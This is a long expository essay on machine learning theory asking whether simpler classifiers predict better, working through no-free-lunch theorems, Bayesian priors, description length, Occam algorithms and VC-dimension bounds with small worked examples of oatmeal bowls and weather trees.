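Before scoring classifiers on new objects, an experimenter testing the thesis has to fix the attributes, the form of the classifiers (including which tests a tree may use) and the measure of size. They also have to decide whether to measure classifiers as written or in their shortest equivalent form. Otherwise, whatever the scores, a defender of the thesis could choose a language in which the more accurate classifier is simpler, and a critic could choose one in which it is more complex.

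One testable version is that, among decision trees that use the attributes supplied with a public data set and agree on the class of every training object, those with fewer nodes usually have higher off-training-set accuracy. This could be true even if the corresponding claim about neural networks and weight norms is false, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. It could also be true of the attributes that people usually record but false of other attributes carrying the same information. A tree's size would then be useful evidence about its accuracy only to someone who had reason to trust the attributes.

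## What must be assumed about the task before simplicity can help?

An experimenter who has fixed the attributes and the measure of size can say which of two classifiers the Occam thesis favours. Whether that classifier tends to predict better depends on which tasks come up, which mathematics alone can't determine. In the 1990s Cullen Schaffer and David Wolpert proved results that make this precise. An example with eight possible objects shows how these results work.

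### Eight bowls of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald use bowls of oatmeal as their example. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or odourless, which makes eight kinds. Suppose a learner has tried the four cold kinds and the hot, dull, odourless kind, and none was tasty.

Two decision trees fit these data. The smaller is a single leaf that labels every bowl "not tasty". The larger has five nodes and labels a bowl "tasty" if it is hot and bright. The three untried kinds can be tasty or not in eight combinations, and the table shows how many kinds each tree would get right in each combination.

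| Hot, bright, odourless | Hot, dull, reeking | Hot, bright, reeking | Smaller tree | Larger tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | not | not | 3 | 1 |
| not | not | tasty | 2 | 2 |
| not | tasty | not | 2 | 0 |
| not | tasty | tasty | 1 | 1 |
| tasty | not | not | 2 | 2 |
| tasty | not | tasty | 1 | 3 |
| tasty | tasty | not | 1 | 1 |
| tasty | tasty | tasty | 0 | 2 |

Both columns of scores add up to 12. If all eight rows are equally likely, each tree gets 1.5 of the three untried bowls right on average, the same as coin flips. Any other classifier would also average 1.5, whatever its size, because it is right about each untried bowl in exactly four rows. The smaller tree scores higher than the other in two rows, lower in two and the same in four, so it is no more likely to predict better.

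If two classifiers agree on the training set and there are only two classes, then for every possible task on which the smaller one predicts better, there is another on which the larger one predicts better by the same margin. Reversing the true class of every object the two classifiers disagree about turns one task into the other.

Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, stated the general result that a learner's good performance in some situations must be offset by equally bad performance in others. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that for any two learners, loosely speaking, as many true relationships favour the first as favour the second when they are scored on cases outside the training set. This holds even if one uses cross-validation and the other uses "anti-cross-validation", which picks whatever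 did worst on the held-back data. Such results are now called no-free-lunch theorems. They don't refute the Occam thesis, but they mean that if it is true, it is true because of some fact about the tasks.

### Real tasks are not spread evenly

The obvious reply is that the eight rows are not equally likely. Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accept Schaffer's law as mathematics but argue that adding up performance over all possible relationships, regardless of how probable each is, matters only in a "uniformly random universe". Nobody could learn anything in such a universe. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that someone who assumed we live in one would have to think, after a thousand years of blue skies, that tomorrow's sky is as likely to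 be green as blue. Treating all the rows as equally likely assumes that the five bowls already tried are no evidence about the other three, so it is not as neutral as it looks.

Webb confined the thesis to real-world tasks, arguing that people choose the attributes in these tasks with the class in mind. They also want a relationship that the available classifiers can capture. Few researchers would mind if their program failed to predict the output of a random number generator. Few would mind much if C4.5 failed to predict the number of missing values in an object's record, since its trees cannot test whether a value is missing.

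This is a good argument that real tasks are learnable, but it doesn't show that they favour small classifiers. If *q* is the probability that the smaller classifier is right about a given unseen object, then

expected lead of the smaller classifier = the sum of (2*q* − 1) over the unseen objects on which the two disagree.

For the two trees, these objects are the hot, bright bowls. The smaller tree has the better expected score if such bowls are more likely to be unpleasant than tasty, and the larger tree does if they are more likely to be tasty. An uneven spread of tasks can therefore favor either tree.

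Tasks can also have a great deal of structure that favours no classifier, as Lattimore and Hutter note. Suppose the three untried kinds of bowl are either all tasty or all unpleasant, with equal probability. Each prediction a classifier makes is then right in one case and wrong in the other, so every classifier still averages 1.5 correct predictions out of three.

*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses the general condition as an inner product. Each possible true relationship has two numbers, one for how probable it is and one for how well the learner's guesses suit it. Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives the inner product. A preference for small trees helps to the extent that small trees get the probable relationships right.

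Wolpert answered critics of the even spread by arguing that there are also as many *distributions* over tasks that favour one learner as favour the other, so anyone who relies on a particular learner has to show that the actual distribution favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this argument has the same problem, because counting all distributions equally needs a defence too, and Wolpert hasn't given one. They do accept a weaker result that needs no averaging, which is that every rule for choosing a classifier from data alone does badly in some situation where another rule does well.

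They also doubt that machine learning rests on one big assumption about the world. They follow the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that every inductive inference needs some assumption, but that all inferences need not share the same one. A hospital and a bank, for example, might have unrelated reasons to expect a short rule to work. This is a sensible defence of preferring simplicity in a particular case, but it is less useful for defending the Occam thesis, which is about real-world tasks in general and so requires them to have something in common.

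Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that real classification tasks share low complexity. If labels are assigned by coin flips, there is less than one chance in a million that any program could shorten the list of labels by more than about 21 bits. They showed that real labels can be shortened far more than this. If a trained network gives the right class a high probability, it can be used to store the labels in few bits, since only the surprising labels take many. For most of the tables of data they tried, and for two standard collections of photographs, the total was well below the number of bits needed to list the labels directly, even after counting the network itself and the decoding program. The classes in the tables were equally common, so the savings did not come from one class being more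 frequent.

Goldblum and colleagues also turned rows from tables about flight delays, clicks on advertisements and other subjects into images with one pixel per attribute. Networks designed for photographs still predicted the classes well, although neighbouring pixels had no special connection. An upper limit on error, calculated from the networks' compressed size, was close to their actual error. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that such limits are tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, so the link between compressibility and accuracy depends on an assumption about the task. Goldblum and colleagues could agree, since they claim that real tasks meet this assumption.

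Their evidence is strong against the assumption that all tasks are equally likely, but it bears less directly on the choice between two classifiers that fit the same data. If the labels of a million objects can be compressed to 300,000 bits, they are certainly not random, but their shortest description is still enormous, and we can't tell from this compression whether a tree with eight nodes will predict better than one with thirteen.

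### Equal fit leaves the odds where they were

Another hope is that the training data themselves could favour the simpler classifier. Under the strict reading of identical performance they cannot, on a common assumption about errors. By Bayes's theorem, if A and B are two classifiers, one of which might be the true one, then

P(A given the labels) / P(B given the labels) = [P(labels given A) / P(labels given B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

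The last fraction is the prior odds, meaning how much more probable A was than B before anyone saw the labels. Suppose there are two classes, and each recorded label has the same probability *e* of being wrong, whatever the object and whatever the other labels. If a classifier is true and disagrees with *k* of the *n* recorded labels, the probability of getting those labels is

*e*^*k* × (1 − *e*)^(*n* − *k*).

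Two classifiers that give every training object the same class have the same *k*, so the fraction in square brackets is 1 and the data don't change the odds. In the earlier example of ten objects, classifiers A and B both disagreed with one label. If *e* is 10%, the probability of the labels is about 3.9% under each classifier. Someone who thought A three times as probable as B before seeing the data should still think so afterwards. The data may have ruled out many rivals, but that raises the probabilities of A and B by the same factor.

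The equal-rate reading gives the same result, because only the number of disagreements matters. The within-limits reading gives a different result, because each extra disagreement divides a classifier's probability by nine when *e* is 10%. Classifier D, with two errors, therefore falls behind A by a factor of nine even if a statistical test finds no significant difference between them.

The assumption about errors makes some difference here. If mistakes are more common near the border between two classes, two classifiers can agree on every training object and still give the labels different probabilities, because they draw the border in different places. But this could favor the larger classifier as easily as the smaller one.

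So when the assumption holds, only the prior can separate strictly matched classifiers. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, compares Occam's razor to a broken thermometer, since it always points to "simple", however complex the truth is. A stuck thermometer can still be a good guide to a room that stays at the temperature it shows. Similarly, size could be a good guide to accuracy if most tasks people bring to a learner have simple answers, but one would have to know that they do. Kelly objects that justifying the razor by giving simple theories a high prior is circular, because the same move could "explain" any other preference.

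### Families of classifiers and single classifiers

Many Bayesians would object that they don't need to build simplicity into the prior, because probability theory already penalises complexity. *It's all in your head* (2026) recounts the history of this "automatic" razor. It cites David MacKay, who worked on Bayesian methods for neural networks, as explaining that complicated models spread their predictions thinly. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains, a flexible model could fit many possible data sets, so it may give less probability to the one that occurred than a simpler model does.

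The reasoning is correct, but a "model" here is a family of classifiers. Consider two families for the oatmeal:

- The small family has two members, "everything is tasty" and "nothing is tasty".
- The large family has sixteen members, which are all the classifiers that use only temperature and colour.

Suppose the labels contain no errors and each family divides its probability equally among its members. One of the small family's two members fits the five bowls, so the data have probability 1/2 under that family. Only two of the large family's sixteen members fit, the same two trees as before, so the data have probability 1/8 under that family. The data therefore favour the small family by four to one, a ratio called the Bayesian Occam factor.

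If each family starts with a probability of 1/2, the smaller tree has a prior of 1/4 + 1/32, or 9/32, because it belongs to both families. The larger tree has a prior of 1/32, so the odds favor the smaller tree nine to one before anyone tastes a bowl. Tasting doesn't change those odds, since both trees fit the results. All of the smaller tree's advantage comes from giving a family of two as much probability as a family of sixteen.

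Kelly makes this criticism in general terms. If a simple theory can be true in one way and a complex one in *k* ways, giving the two theories equal priors makes each version of the complex theory *k* times less probable than the simple theory. We could just as well give each version the same prior as the simple theory. If we give all sixteen classifiers in the large family the same prior, and ignore the small family because both its members are already included, the two trees start equally probable and remain so.

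The Occam factor helps choose between families of classifiers, such as when deciding whether to use colour at all. But the Occam thesis compares two finished classifiers, and by then the data can't distinguish them any further.

### The most probable classifier can be a worse predictor

Suppose that someone does have good reason to think small trees more probable. It still doesn't follow that the smaller of two trees should be expected to predict better. Imagine that after the five bowls only three trees remain possible:

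| Tree | Nodes | Probability of being true | Expected number right, out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is tasty | 1 | 40% | 1.49 |
| Tasty if hot and either bright or reeking, or both | 7 | 31% | 1.51 |
| Tasty if hot and either bright or reeking, but not both | 9 | 29% | 1.89 |

Every smaller tree is more probable than every larger one, yet expected accuracy rises with size. The one-node tree has the best chance of being exactly right. But the other two trees, with a combined probability of 60%, both classify the hot, bright, odourless bowl and the hot, dull, reeking bowl as tasty. The nine-node tree gives the same answers for those two bowls and matches the one-node tree on the third, so it has a 60% probability of getting more bowls right than the one-node tree.

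To predict as accurately as possible, a learner should give each object its most probable class. The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of all the classifiers that assign the object to that class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald define the Bayesian learner's classifier this way. The resulting classifier may be large, and it may differ from every classifier that had much probability.

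If only two classifiers are possible, the more probable one is also expected to predict better. But training sets usually leave far more than two, and the weather data left over four million. A defender of the thesis therefore needs to assume both that simple classifiers are probable and that the remaining probability is not concentrated on classifiers that contradict the smaller classifier on the objects where it and its rival disagree.

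### Attempts to justify a simplicity prior

One argument for favouring small classifiers uses only the fact that probabilities add up to 1. Fewer than a thousand classifiers can each have a probability above 0.1%. If there are infinitely many classifiers but only finitely many of each size, then beyond some size they must all be below that level. The same is true of any other level, however low, so classifiers must eventually become very improbable as their size increases.

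However, a prior could favour larger trees up to a million nodes and only then begin to fall. The argument also works for any other way of numbering the classifiers, including one that puts a few very large trees first. And it doesn't apply if the number of possible classifiers is finite. There are 2³⁶ classifiers for the weather mornings, for example, and a prior could give them all the same probability.

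#### Counting the ways to write a classifier

Woodward and colleagues offer a justification based on counting. Many programs or trees compute the same classifier, and simple classifiers tend to have more of them. A tree drawn at random is therefore more likely to compute a simple classifier.

The oatmeal example is small enough to check. There are 74 trees that use only temperature and colour and never test the same feature twice on one path. Nine of them classify every bowl as "not tasty". One of these is a single leaf, and the other eight test one or both features but have the same label at every leaf. Only four trees classify a bowl as "tasty" exactly when it is hot and bright.

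| Classifier | Nodes in its smallest tree | Trees that compute it | Trees left after removing those with pointless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is tasty | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Tasty if hot | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Tasty if hot and bright | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Tasty if hot or bright, but not both | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Among all 74 trees, the simpler classifiers are indeed more common. But nearly all the extra trees contain questions whose answers make no difference. If we exclude those trees, 26 remain, and the order reverses: "tasty if hot and bright" is now twice as common as "nothing is tasty", because one can ask its two questions in either order. The counting argument thus depends on giving separate weight to trees that any sensible programmer would tidy up. It also needs a reason why the tasks in the world should resemble trees drawn at random. (A similar count, over the weights of neural networks, is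 behind one explanation of why they predict well.)

Woodward and colleagues think one should prefer the larger set of equivalent hypotheses. Because that set happens to contain the simplest hypothesis, brevity only appears to improve predictions.

Wolpert (1990), in *The Relationship Between Occam's Razor and Convergent Guessing*, goes further and does not use size to measure simplicity at all. The "simplest" guess turns out to be the one that the largest number of possible classifiers of a given kind would make. Wolpert argues that if the average guess gets closer to the truth as examples accumulate, the most common guess should too. Anyone who believes that more data will help then has a reason to use this version of the razor. Wolpert considers program length and the number of parameters irrelevant to accuracy in themselves, and accepts that the razor's usefulness ultimately depends on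 the problems we are likely to meet.

#### Description length

Minimum description length, a method that Kelly credits to Jorma Rissanen, chooses the classifier that gives the shortest total message when one writes down

bits for the classifier + bits for correcting its mistakes on the training labels.

This is a reasonable way to trade size against fit. But two strictly matched classifiers make the same mistakes, and the corrections take the same number of bits, so the method picks the classifier with the shorter description. This follows the advice that the Occam thesis is supposed to support, but provides no evidence for the thesis.

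Minimum message length, a related method, makes the role of the prior explicit. A classifier with probability *P* gets a description of about −log₂ *P* bits, so each extra bit halves the probability. If a code uses two bits for every node of a weather tree, the eight-node tree takes 16 bits and the thirteen-node tree takes 26, which amounts to treating the smaller tree as 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable. Another code could write the larger tree as "0" and begin every other description with "1". The larger tree would then take one bit and the smaller one 17. Only a few classifiers can have short codewords, but this limit doesn't determine which ones should. Kelly notes that practitioners know they have to tune the code to the problem.

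#### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior meant to work for every problem. It gives a list of labels the probability that a universal machine, fed coin flips as its program, produces output beginning with that list. A program of *k* bits contributes 2^−*k*, so lists with short programs get most of the probability. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that this respects both Occam's razor and Epicurus's principle of keeping every explanation that fits the evidence.

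Lattimore and Hutter proved that tasks drawn from a version of this prior offer a free lunch, but they call the result "extremely weak". It guarantees only that some learner does better than chance when the set of objects is large enough and all but a fixed number of them are in the training set. The learner in their proof sketch guesses class 1 if every training object belonged to class 1, and otherwise guesses at random.

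They have a more useful theorem about a learner that always picks the simplest labelling consistent with the training data. If the training objects are well chosen and make up a small share of the total, and the set of objects is itself easy to describe, the learner's error rate on the rest is at most roughly

2 × (complexity of the true labelling in bits) / (number of training objects).

If the true labelling takes 1,000 bits and there are 100,000 training objects out of a million, the limit is about 2%, plus up to one more percentage point for constants that depend on the machine. With fourteen mornings, those constants alone push the limit above 100%, so it rules nothing out. The theorem supports preferring simplicity when the true labelling is simple and data are plentiful, but it does not assume or prove that the true labelling is simple.

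Critics dispute defenders' claim that Solomonoff's prior is objective. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that the prior, like Kolmogorov complexity, depends on the choice of machine and is not computable. Computable approximations exist, but they do not always converge with one another, so more data may not remove the disagreement. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, also maintains that there is no universal prior.

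### Enough data, and the right data

Even when the true classifier is simple, the simplest classifier that fits the training data can predict badly if the training objects are badly chosen. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of sixteen objects, written as the four-digit binary strings from 0000 to 1111, where each object's class is its first digit. If the training set consists of the first eight, they all belong to class 0, so the simplest classifier that fits probably puts everything in class 0 and gets the other eight wrong.

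Dragan Gamberger and Nada Lavrač, in *Conditions for Occam's Razor Applicability and Noise Elimination* (1997), proposed conditions that exclude such cases. The training labels should contain no errors, and there should be enough examples that no classifier simpler than the true one fits them. Gamberger and Lavrač call such a training set saturated. The eight strings fail the second condition because "always 0" fits them and is simpler than the true classifier. If a label is wrong, the simplest classifier that fits may instead have to be more complicated than the true one to reproduce the error.

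A learner that doesn't know the truth can't check directly whether its training set is saturated. It can watch whether the smallest classifier that fits keeps growing as examples arrive, but a constant size doesn't prove saturation. In the example, the size would have stayed the same through all eight strings and then jumped at the ninth. The conditions also apply only to the simplest classifier that fits. If two classifiers are both larger than the truth, a saturated training set gives no general reason to expect the smaller one to predict better.

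## Do the learning theorems called Occam's razor support the thesis?

Assumptions about tasks are hard to defend, so a supporter of the Occam thesis might look for an argument that needs none. Learning theory has theorems that hold whatever the true relationship between attributes and classes, and textbooks call some of them "Occam's razor". The best known comes from the 1987 paper by Blumer and colleagues. Nobody disputes the mathematics, but people disagree about whether it gives any reason to expect the simpler of two fitting classifiers to predict better.

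### From a perfect fit to a ceiling on error

The theorems start from the fact that a bad classifier is unlikely to fit many examples by luck. Suppose a classifier gets more than a share *e* of fresh draws wrong. If the *m* training objects are independent draws from the same source, the probability that it gets all of them right is at most

(1 − *e*)^*m*, which is at most exp(−*em*).

A classifier that errs on 5% of fresh draws, for example, has a 0.6% chance of fitting 100 examples.

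This applies to one classifier picked before anyone sees the data. A learner searches through many, and one of the bad ones might get lucky. With *N* candidates, the probability that any bad one fits is at most *N* × exp(−*em*). Setting this equal to a small failure probability *d* and solving for *e* gives a ceiling. With probability at least 1 − *d*, every candidate that fits has an error rate of at most

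(ln *N* + ln(1/*d*)) / *m*.

Li, Tromp and Vitányi state the same result in *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, solved for the number of examples. We can apply it to the earlier case of ten enormous weather trees written down before looking at any data. If the fourteen mornings were independent draws and *d* is 5%, any of the ten trees that fits has an error rate of at most 38%. For all 2³⁶ possible weather classifiers, the formula gives a limit of 200%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

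So far every candidate has the same ceiling. To give short classifiers a lower one, we can share out the failure probability unequally. Take a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another. If we add up 2^−*L* over all the codewords, where *L* is the length of each in bits, the total is at most 1. We can therefore allow each classifier a failure probability of *d* × 2^−*L*, and the shares will add up to no more than *d*. Setting exp(−*em*) equal to a classifier's own share gives

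*e* = (*L* ln 2 + ln(1/*d*)) / *m*.

With probability at least 1 − *d*, every classifier that fits the training set has an error rate no higher than the ceiling for its length. Here are the ceilings when *d* is 5%.

| Length of the classifier | Ceiling with 1,000 examples | Ceiling with 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| 200 bits | 14.2% | 1.4% |
| 2,000 bits | none (the formula gives 139%) | 13.9% |

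Webb's thesis also covers pairs that make the same mistakes on the training set. A similar theorem handles these by adding a margin to the training error, equal to the square root of (*L* ln 2 + ln(1/*d*)) / (2*m*). With 1,000 examples, the margin is 9.2 percentage points for a 20-bit classifier and 26.6 points for a 200-bit one.

### What Blumer and colleagues proved

Blumer and colleagues wanted to know what can be learned efficiently. They used Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, in which a learner must, with high probability, return a classifier with a low error rate. A natural strategy is to return the shortest classifier that fits, but Keinath-Esmail and Louis explain that finding it is NP-hard for some kinds of classifier, meaning no known method does it in a reasonable time on large inputs.

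Blumer and colleagues therefore asked for less. What they called an Occam algorithm must run in a reasonable time and return a classifier that fits all *m* examples and takes at most

*s*^*c* × *m*^*α* bits.

Here *s* is the length of the true classifier, the constant *c* is at least 1, and the constant *α* is at least 0 but less than 1. They proved that any such algorithm is an efficient learner in Valiant's sense.

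The requirement that *α* be less than 1 matters most. Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in the textbook *An Introduction to Computational Learning Theory*, point out that any data can be fitted by storing them in a table and giving an arbitrary answer for everything else. With 40 yes-or-no attributes, the table takes 41 bits per example, so its length grows as fast as the data and the formula's ceiling stays above 2,800% however many examples there are. If a classifier's length grows more slowly than the number of examples, its ceiling falls towards zero.

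Such a classifier can still be much longer than the true one. Suppose the true classifier takes 10 bits, *c* is 1 and *α* is one half. With 10,000 examples, an Occam algorithm may return a classifier of 1,000 bits, whose ceiling is 7.0%. With a million, it may return one of 10,000 bits, whose ceiling is 0.7%, ten times lower even though the classifier is ten times longer. The theorem requires only that a classifier be short compared with the data, whereas the Occam thesis compares two classifiers that fit the same data.

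### Why a lower ceiling does not mean a lower error

A 20-bit classifier that errs on 1.5% of fresh draws and a 200-bit classifier that errs on 1% are both below their respective upper bounds of 1.7% and 14.2%. To conclude that the shorter one is better, we would need a lower bound on the longer one's error rate. Length alone can't provide one, because a long classifier may make no errors. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the related point that, in learning theory generally, a method with no guarantee may still predict well.

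The ceilings also depend on the code. Suppose we swap the codewords of these two classifiers before seeing the data. The theorem still applies, but now the first classifier has the ceiling of 14.2% and the second has 1.7%, although their actual error rates haven't changed. We could also combine the two codes by starting each codeword with a bit that indicates which code it comes from. Both classifiers then have a 21-bit codeword and a ceiling of 1.8%.

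We may not choose the code after seeing which classifiers fit, because we could then give a short codeword to whichever classifier happened to fit, and the failure probabilities would no longer add up to *d*. In a well-known textbook that Sterkenburg discusses, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David first present this kind of bound as a formal justification of Occam's razor. They then concede that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses", and that what matters is fixing the code independently of the training set.

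For pairs like the two weather trees, the ceilings would hardly differ anyway. At two bits per node, the trees take 16 and 26 bits. With only fourteen mornings, the formula gives both a ceiling above 100%. With a thousand independent draws, the ceilings would be 1.4% and 2.1%.

### Small sets of complicated classifiers

Nine years before Blumer and colleagues, Judea Pearl studied how the complexity of a classifier relates to its credibility. He considered sets containing every classifier below some level of complexity, and found that lower levels came with better guarantees. But in a passage that Sterkenburg quotes, Pearl warned that simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis", because an arbitrary set of the same size would have given identical results. Keinath-Esmail and Louis list Schaffer's 1993 paper on pruning among several later works that make the same objection.

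The derivation shows why Pearl was right. The formula for *N* candidates includes their number but none of their other properties. Short classifiers get a strong guarantee because there are few of them. Any equally small set of classifiers gets the same guarantee if one chooses it before seeing the data.

Cosma Shalizi gives an extreme example in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010). He numbers all possible rules and considers only those whose number is *p*^(*p*^*p*) for some prime *p* no larger than the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, there are 168 such rules. If the numbering runs from the shortest rule to the longest, nearly all of them are enormous, and the rule for *p* = 7 takes about 2.3 million bits. Yet if one of the 168 fits all 1,000 examples, the ceiling on its error rate is 0.8%, lower than the ceiling for a 20-bit classifier.

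A defender could call these rules simple because "the rule for *p* = 7" is a short description, but it is short only in a language built around this particular set. Any small set chosen in advance allows such a language, since one can number its members. Shalizi adds that a random set of about the same size would work equally well. If belonging to such a set makes a classifier "simple", the word no longer means anything like having few nodes.

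There are few short classifiers, so limiting a search to them automatically gives a good guarantee. This may partly explain the razor's good reputation, but the guarantee comes from limiting the search.

### The anti-Occam argument

In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), Daniel Herrmann expresses the objection as a theorem. He argues that if the result of Blumer and colleagues justifies favouring simple classifiers, then a very similar result justifies an "Anti-Occam's Razor" that favours complex ones.

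Keinath-Esmail and Louis set out Herrmann's argument before replying to it. The proof about Occam algorithms needs a limited list of candidates, at least one of which fits the data. A learner doesn't know the true classifier, so it can't be sure that the true one is on its list of simple candidates. Herrmann infers that the proof relies on an unstated assumption that some classifier on the list is similar enough to the truth to fit. If we may assume that about a list of the simplest classifiers, we may also assume it about an equally long list of the most complex ones. An "anti-Occam" algorithm that searches the second list then needs no more examples than an Occam algorithm.

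Keinath-Esmail and Louis object that the "most complex" classifiers may not exist. One can write the same classifier in endlessly many ways, so there may be no longest description. Counting only the shortest description of each classifier would help, but finding it can be NP-hard. Shalizi thinks this objection is unfair. In his view, both anti-Occam and Occam algorithms are well defined but depend on how one represents the classifiers.

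Their other, better objection is that an Occam algorithm doesn't need the similarity assumption. Its definition allows it to return classifiers at least as long as the true one, so the true classifier is always among its candidates. A list of the most complex classifiers may not include the true one, and extending the list enough to guarantee that it does would make it far too long.

Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no attributes, and we want an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence. If the true classifier can be described in at most 20 bits, a list of all classifiers up to that length will include it, and about 340 examples are enough. If we know only that its description takes more than 20 bits, the list must include almost all of the 2^1,048,576 possible classifiers. The formula then gives 14.5 million examples, although there are only about a million different objects.

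Complexity has a minimum but need not have a maximum, so a learner that knows nothing about the truth can start with the shortest candidates and work upwards until it reaches the true one. This is a practical advantage, but Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept that any other whole-number measure with a lowest value could in principle provide it. The advantage also concerns the order of search. When two classifiers both fit, finding one of them earlier doesn't show that it will predict better.

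Keinath-Esmail and Louis find faults in anti-Occam algorithms but concede that these do not defeat Herrmann's general argument. They agree with Herrmann that Occam algorithms give no epistemic justification for Occam's razor. They suspect that Blumer and colleagues never meant to offer one, and describe the remarks about the razor in the 1987 paper as "decorative prose".

Herrmann also complained that the theorem shows only that an Occam algorithm is a learner, when it would be more interesting to show that every learnable set of classifiers has an Occam algorithm. Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt had proved something close to this in 1990. For many sets, one can take a learner that makes few mistakes and add a list of exceptions for the training objects it gets wrong. The result fits the data and is still fairly short. Zaman Keinath-Esmail later showed in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*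 (2023) that their conclusion does not depend on their particular definition of learning.

This means that where learning is possible, there is often a fairly short classifier that fits. It doesn't follow that a shorter one would predict better than a longer one, and Keinath-Esmail and Louis don't draw that conclusion.

### The case for simple sets

Counting candidates doesn't work when there are infinitely many. The usual replacement is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of capacity. A set of classifiers *shatters* a group of objects if, for every way of labelling them, some classifier in the set gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group the set shatters.

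Rules that classify a person as positive if their age is above some cut-off have a VC dimension of 1, even though there are infinitely many cut-offs. This is because they can label any one person either way, but no cut-off makes a 30-year-old positive and a 50-year-old negative. Rules that classify everyone between two ages as positive have a VC dimension of 2. They can label two people of different ages in all four ways, but can't make the youngest and oldest of three people positive and the middle one negative. The one-parameter sine classifiers have an infinite VC dimension.

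In 1989 Blumer and colleagues proved a version of their theorem for a set with VC dimension *v*. Keinath-Esmail and Louis reproduce it. With probability at least 1 − *d*, every classifier in the set that fits the training data has an error rate of at most *e*, provided that the number of examples is at least as large as both

(4/*e*) log₂(2/*d*) and (8*v*/*e*) log₂(13/*e*).

If *e* and *d* are both 5%, about 1,300 examples are enough for the cut-off rules and about 2,600 for the rules with two ages. All the rules in a set get the same guarantee, whether a cut-off is 40 or a number with fifty decimal places.

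The VC dimension, like any measure of capacity, can't distinguish between the two weather trees. It is 0 for either tree alone, and 36 for the set of all trees over the four attributes, because those trees can label the 36 possible mornings in every way.

Sterkenburg bases what he calls the "core argument" for Occam's razor on this theory. Enough data will give two guarantees, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the set of classifiers has a finite VC dimension. With high probability, the training error of every classifier in the set is close to its error on fresh draws, and a learner that picks the classifier with the lowest training error does nearly as well as the best one in the set. Both guarantees get stronger as the VC dimension falls, so anyone who wants them has a reason to choose a simple set.

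This is a reason to prefer simplicity even if the truth is complicated, but Sterkenburg attaches important conditions. The error rate of the learner's classifier is the sum of two parts:

the error of the best classifier in the set + the learner's shortfall from that best classifier.

The theory limits only the second part, the shortfall. Choosing a set with one classifier would make the shortfall zero, but we couldn't learn anything, and the classifier might be terrible. We have to use knowledge of the task to judge which sets are likely to contain a good classifier, and that knowledge is usually a reason to choose larger ones.

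Sterkenburg also warns that the guarantees concern what is likely before we draw the data. Strictly, they don't establish how good the particular classifier we end up with is. To judge that classifier, we need a further step, such as arguing that we shouldn't expect to have drawn one of the rare misleading training sets.

### Trading fit for simplicity

Choosing one simple set in advance is often too restrictive. In a 2026 paper, Sterkenburg extends the argument to regularization, which means accepting a worse fit to the training data in return for simplicity. The method he defends is called structural risk minimization. The user arranges sets of classifiers in a sequence, such as trees with at most one question, trees with at most two, and so on. The learner then picks the classifier with the lowest total of

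training error + a penalty for the first set that contains the classifier.

The penalty is roughly proportional to the square root of (*v* + ln(1/*w*) + ln(1/*d*)) / *m*, where *v* is the VC dimension of that set and *w* is a weight the user gives the set in advance.

This is the closest the theory comes to the choice the Occam thesis describes. Two strictly matched classifiers have the same training error, so the penalty decides between them. The eight-node weather tree has three questions and the thirteen-node tree has five. With the sequence above and equal weights, the method picks the smaller tree.

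But a different sequence could reverse the choice. If the first set had contained only the ten enormous trees, and the thirteen-node tree had been one of them, the same method would have preferred it to the eight-node tree. Sterkenburg accepts this and says the guarantees don't imply that one should always prefer a linear classifier to a quadratic one that fits equally well.

Sterkenburg does think regularization can be wise without assuming that the truth is simple. Falco Bargagli Stoffi and two colleagues showed in 2022 that structural risk minimization has a better guarantee than plain error minimization if a simple set contains the truth, and a worse one if a complex set does. Sterkenburg replies that the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. He considers a hundred nested sets with VC dimensions from 1 to 100 and equal weights. By his formula, with *d* at 5%, regularization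 lowers the ceiling on the shortfall if the best classifier is in any of the first 95 sets. The ceiling falls by almost half for the 25th set and rises by only about 2% for the hundredth.

This is a good argument for regularizing when there are many sets to choose from. It is less reassuring if the truth is in one of the last sets and the original guarantee was already too weak to be useful. Sterkenburg answers that we would probably get a warning, because the chosen classifier would either have a high training error or come from late in the sequence. We could then try a different sequence.

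He also proves that a learner that only minimizes training error can't have even a weaker guarantee if the combined set has an infinite VC dimension. But he leaves open whether some other method, perhaps cross-validation, could do as well without an explicit penalty for complexity.

### What the theorems offer someone choosing between two classifiers

The ceilings can still be useful to someone who needs assurance more than the best possible accuracy. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 examples and won't use a classifier unless it can show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. The 20-bit classifier qualifies if the hospital fixed the code in advance. The 200-bit one does not, but it would qualify if it classified all of 60 held-back objects correctly, because that gives a ceiling just under 5% for a classifier of any length. By the same calculation, the 20-bit classifier's ceiling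 of 1.7% is about what a perfect score on 178 held-back objects would give.

The ceilings also limit how much accuracy a person can lose by choosing the shorter classifier. If its error rate is at most 1.7%, no rival can beat it by more than 1.7 percentage points. Someone who chooses the 200-bit classifier could lose as much as 14.2 points. A cautious person might reasonably choose the shorter one for that reason alone, but the longer one could still be better in most cases.

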